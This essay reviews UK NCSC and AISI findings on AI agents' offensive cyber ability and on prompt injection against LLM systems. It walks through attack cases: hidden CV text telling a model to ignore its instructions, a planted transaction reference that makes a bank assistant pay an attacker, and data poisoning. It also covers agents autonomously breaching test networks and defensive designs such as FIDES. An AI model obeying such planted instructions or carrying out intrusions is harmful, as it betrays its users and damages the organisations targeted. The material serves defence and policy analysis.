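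An agent can tell immediately whether an attempt to open a locked account has worked. It is much harder for the agent to tell whether it has stayed hidden, because there may be no error message when it fails, and defenders who notice it are unlikely to reveal that they have.

Early agents still needed some human checking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Hallucination, the flaw that David C and Paul J had put first, slowed the group down, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

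AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had some access. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months.

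AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both these OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

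| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. In the 2023 argument, a human expert did this work. The models also moved through a network, a task for which the NCSC's 2024 table listed minimal uplift for most attackers and none for novices.

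The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The models started without login details, but a configuration mistake gave them more internal access than AISI had intended. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that the network was smaller than most companies', had no real users and was not being defended. Because there were no defenders, the results don't show whether the models could avoid detection, which is the part of an attack that gives an agent the least feedback.

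### Attacks in late 2026

For much of 2026, real attacks did not keep pace with test results. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nonetheless argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could.

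The NCSC's annual review followed on 3 November. Its chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but leave their goals much the same. The review calls it "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports in the year to August and rated 80 of the incidents as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on familiar methods, such as exploiting known flaws and using stolen passwords.

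Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the review also predicted that defenders would keep a "structural advantage" because they control the systems under attack. Chismon's view is compatible with this prediction if defenders need time and money to use their advantage. According to the review, the advantage does depend on investment.

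Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had faced agents that combined software originally meant for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and learned immediately from their failures, but they exploited only old weaknesses. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

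The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. David C and Paul J's warning that bad advice might get a criminal caught sooner still has some merit, though the NCSC cautioned that future tools may be stealthier.

These attacks do not quite refute the forecast of May 2025, because they were heavily automated but not advanced, and the advanced Zero Energy runs took place in a laboratory. But the reason behind the forecast is now much weaker, because a skilled attacker no longer has to supervise each step.

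The NCSC responded to AISI's results the day they appeared, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC cautioned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government's basic security standards.

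The NCSC expects open models, which anyone can download, to reach similar ability during 2027. In 2025, AISI found that they were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed to 4 to 6 months. An attacker who runs an open model privately can remove its safeguards and leaves no record of their queries with a provider. If the NCSC is right about the timing, novices will then have an agent that checks its own work, without the refusals that slowed RAND's volunteers.

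## Injection attacks on systems built around a language model

David C and Paul J mentioned injection attacks only to say that LLMs are "prone to" them, though they promised future posts on other emerging threats. On 30 August 2023 the NCSC published two posts about injection attacks. In December 2025 David C went further and argued that there may never be a complete fix.

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions contained in text it was only meant to process. An attacker can inject the text directly by typing it into the system, for example to get a car dealer's chatbot to offer a large discount, or indirectly by leaving it somewhere the system will later read it. The NCSC's example of an indirect attack is a recruitment system that uses an LLM to score applicants' CVs. One applicant adds text that the recruiter can't see, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the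 model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model processes this text along with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

### The two posts of August 2023

Martin R's *Thinking about the security of AI systems* mainly describes the direct form of injection. One of its examples is MathGPT, a service that turned plain English questions into code and ran it. A security researcher worked this out, used it to get into the machine that hosted the service, and extracted a secret access key before reporting the flaw. The damage came from the software around the model, which ran whatever the model wrote.

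In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C imagines a bank whose customers can ask an LLM assistant about their money or give it instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request whose reference contains a hidden instruction to the model. Later the customer asks the assistant, "am I spending more this month?" The assistant reads the transactions to answer, finds the hidden instruction and follows it, sending the customer's money to the attacker's account.

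The attack only adds text to the prompt, as a pasted document does, although David C writes that it "reprograms" the assistant. The theft depends on the assistant being able both to read text that strangers write and to move money. An assistant that could only report on spending might mislead the customer, but it could not pay anyone.

David C therefore advises organisations to design the whole system so they are happy with the "worst case scenario" of whatever they permit the application to do. He compares LLMs to beta software (unfinished software released for testing), which a careful company might not allow to make transactions for customers. Martin R suggests putting a rules-based system on top of the model to block damaging actions. For instance, a bank could use ordinary software to hold every payment to a new recipient until the customer confirms it on another screen.

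Martin R also warns about data poisoning, in which attackers tamper with a model's training data. Research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown that attackers could poison extremely large models even with access to only a very small part of the training data. Poisoning changes the weights, so it can affect everyone who uses the model, whereas an injected instruction works only where the model reads it. A company that buys access to a model usually can't inspect the training data, so its main protection is again to limit what the system can do.

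### The argument of December 2025

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* addresses security professionals who had learned to fix SQL injection and assumed that prompt injection was similar. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a field on a web page, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it.

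David C's argument starts from the fact that databases can enforce a boundary between instructions and data. Programmers do this with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with a gap in it and supply the value for the gap, such as a surname, separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats whatever fills the gap as data, even if it looks like a command.

An LLM has no such boundary between instructions and data. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and it only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark which passages are data, but David C thinks these methods only add the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be.

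David C is right to write "may". Predicting the next token does not force a model to follow instructions planted in a CV, and training can teach it to ignore such instructions most of the time. The premises rule out a guarantee but allow for a low failure rate. Even a low failure rate is poor protection against someone who can keep trying. If a model resists 999 out of every 1,000 planted instructions, an attacker who sends 10,000 emails containing them can expect about ten to work. David C also limits the point to current LLMs, so it might not apply to a future kind of model that processed instructions and data separately.

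According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported in December 2025 that attackers had already used prompt injection to steal secrets through GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, though it described the manipulation of CV screening as theoretical. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese cloud provider had used the technique itself to combat abuse, sending AI agents prompts that sought local data, and said it would stop.

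The expected wave of prompt injection incidents had not arrived by August 2026. Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, a software security non-profit, still ranked the attack first among risks to LLM applications. There may be few known incidents because few companies have yet given models dangerous permissions. Victims may also not notice attacks, since an agent that follows a planted instruction uses its normal access.

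### A deputy that anyone can confuse

David C suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. The bank assistant is one, because it can move the customer's money and the attacker can't. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs inherently confusable because he thinks they can't be fixed, which leaves organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

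His simplest rule is that while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. The rule comes from an exchange on X between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Someone who pays a bank customer can write a payment reference but cannot spend the customer's money, so an assistant shouldn't be able to spend it while reading references. The rule is easy to apply but strict. It would also forbid an assistant to read a supplier's emailed invoice and pay it, a chore people would like to delegate.

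David C wants designers to rely on safeguards outside the model, in ordinary software that applies the same limits whatever text the model receives. He also recommends methods that make attacks harder, such as marking external text as data. He is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Determined attackers have defeated many published defences.

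*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) illustrates how little information a detector may have to work with. The researchers wrote 8,400 emails in pairs that differed only in one clause, which claimed some authority in one email of each pair. They then tested whether two detectors made by Meta could tell the versions apart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59.

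Organisations should also log enough to spot an attack in progress, potentially including the model's full input and output and every use of a tool. An attacker will probably need several attempts, and the failed ones may give early warning. These logs need protecting like any other store of queries. David C says that if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for an LLM.

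### What secure design can guarantee

David C refers developers to two papers from 2025 on designing systems that stay safe even when the model is fooled. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed having a model turn the user's request into a program, which then handles any untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes this among six designs. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

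| Design | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The system loses much of the model's flexibility |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | An attacker can still change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | An attacker can falsify the answer about their own document |
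| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text, which another model reads without tools | An attacker can corrupt what the second model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools | An attacker can still change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The answer can't reflect details that the system has deleted |

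A fixed plan would prevent the theft from the bank customer. To answer a question about spending, the system would fetch the transactions, add them up and reply. A planted transaction reference could not add a payment to that plan, though it might still falsify the answer.

The CV example is harder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate model read each CV and reduce it to a score or a few fixed facts, such as years of experience, which the system uses to rank applicants. Hidden text in one CV can then no longer damage another applicant's chances, but it can still raise the score of the person who wrote it, which is all the applicant in David C's example wanted. This supports his view that designers can limit the harm without being able to remove the flaw.

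The guarantees also apply only to systems built for a particular job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet secure a general-purpose agent with powerful tools. They discuss each design's trade-offs but do not measure them.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built by Microsoft researchers that labels every piece of data by whether it can be trusted and who may see it. If a user asks FIDES to read three emails and add any meeting they mention to a calendar, the main model doesn't see the text of the emails. A second model, which has no tools, reads them and can return only yes or no. The main model then decides whether to create the event, and fixed rules check the labels before any important action goes ahead.

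The team tested FIDES on 97 tasks in four simulated settings, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without the checks allowed 152 successful attacks, while the agent with them allowed none after the team excluded cases that it thought the benchmark had misjudged. Some of the excluded attacks altered text without changing the agent's actions, so this result does not show that the agent's answers were always reliable. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when not under attack.

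| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, which is the comparison a company would make when deciding whether to add protection. Costa and colleagues emphasise instead that it completed about 8 points more than an ordinary agent under the same checks. Newer models should narrow the gap with the unprotected agent, since FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, which made better use of FIDES's features. Some of the gap will remain however good the model is. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it,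 which the checks are meant to prevent.

Later work is less encouraging. *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on system-level defences, warns that existing benchmarks can make such defences look safer and more useful than they are, partly because few test tasks force an agent to change its plan halfway through. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a trial on five models of two such defences, Progent and one modelled on the design by Debenedetti and colleagues. Neither clearly reduced the number of successful attacks, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models with reported figures.

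The researchers adapted both controls to their own test system and limit their conclusions to those versions, so the trial doesn't show that the original designs fail. But any company that uses one of those designs will also have to adapt it, and could lose the protection in the process.

### From blog posts to standards

The NCSC's posts are advice, and the formal documents that followed are more detailed but add few binding requirements. In November 2023 the NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA, issued the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed and the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) also published. The guidelines are for providers of any system that uses AI, including those who build on someone else's model. They recommend, but do not require, that providers take responsibility for their customers' security and be open about how their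 products work.

The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* followed in January 2025. Its 13 principles range from training staff about threats to disposing of old data and models safely. Developers and operators who adopt the code must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and must log what the system and its users do. These requirements closely match David C's advice on privileges and monitoring.

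ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, later in 2025. David C aligned his December advice with it. ETSI has since produced a European standard, EN 304 223, and according to CyberMaterial, the NCSC's 2026 guidance on agents refers to it. Such a standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. A public body or bank could bind its suppliers by writing it into their contracts, which is harder to do with a blog post.

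In May 2026 the NCSC and agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

One of their scenarios is a confused deputy attack on a company's purchasing agent, which has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. No alarm goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent at work.

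The NCSC also issued its own advice on agents. It told organisations to start small, monitor agents for unusual behaviour and plan for failures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the NCSC's statement that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

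On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised, the NCSC added more practical advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency warned organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. For riskier uses, it recommended running agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and blocking network connections by default where possible. It also said each agent should have its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials, and that staff should be able to halt it immediately.

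In May the agencies told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but in August the NCSC explained how to contain agents used for riskier ones. It probably recognised that many organisations would use them for such tasks anyway. The August advice is interim and not binding, and the NCSC said it was still working on the formal guidance that will replace it.
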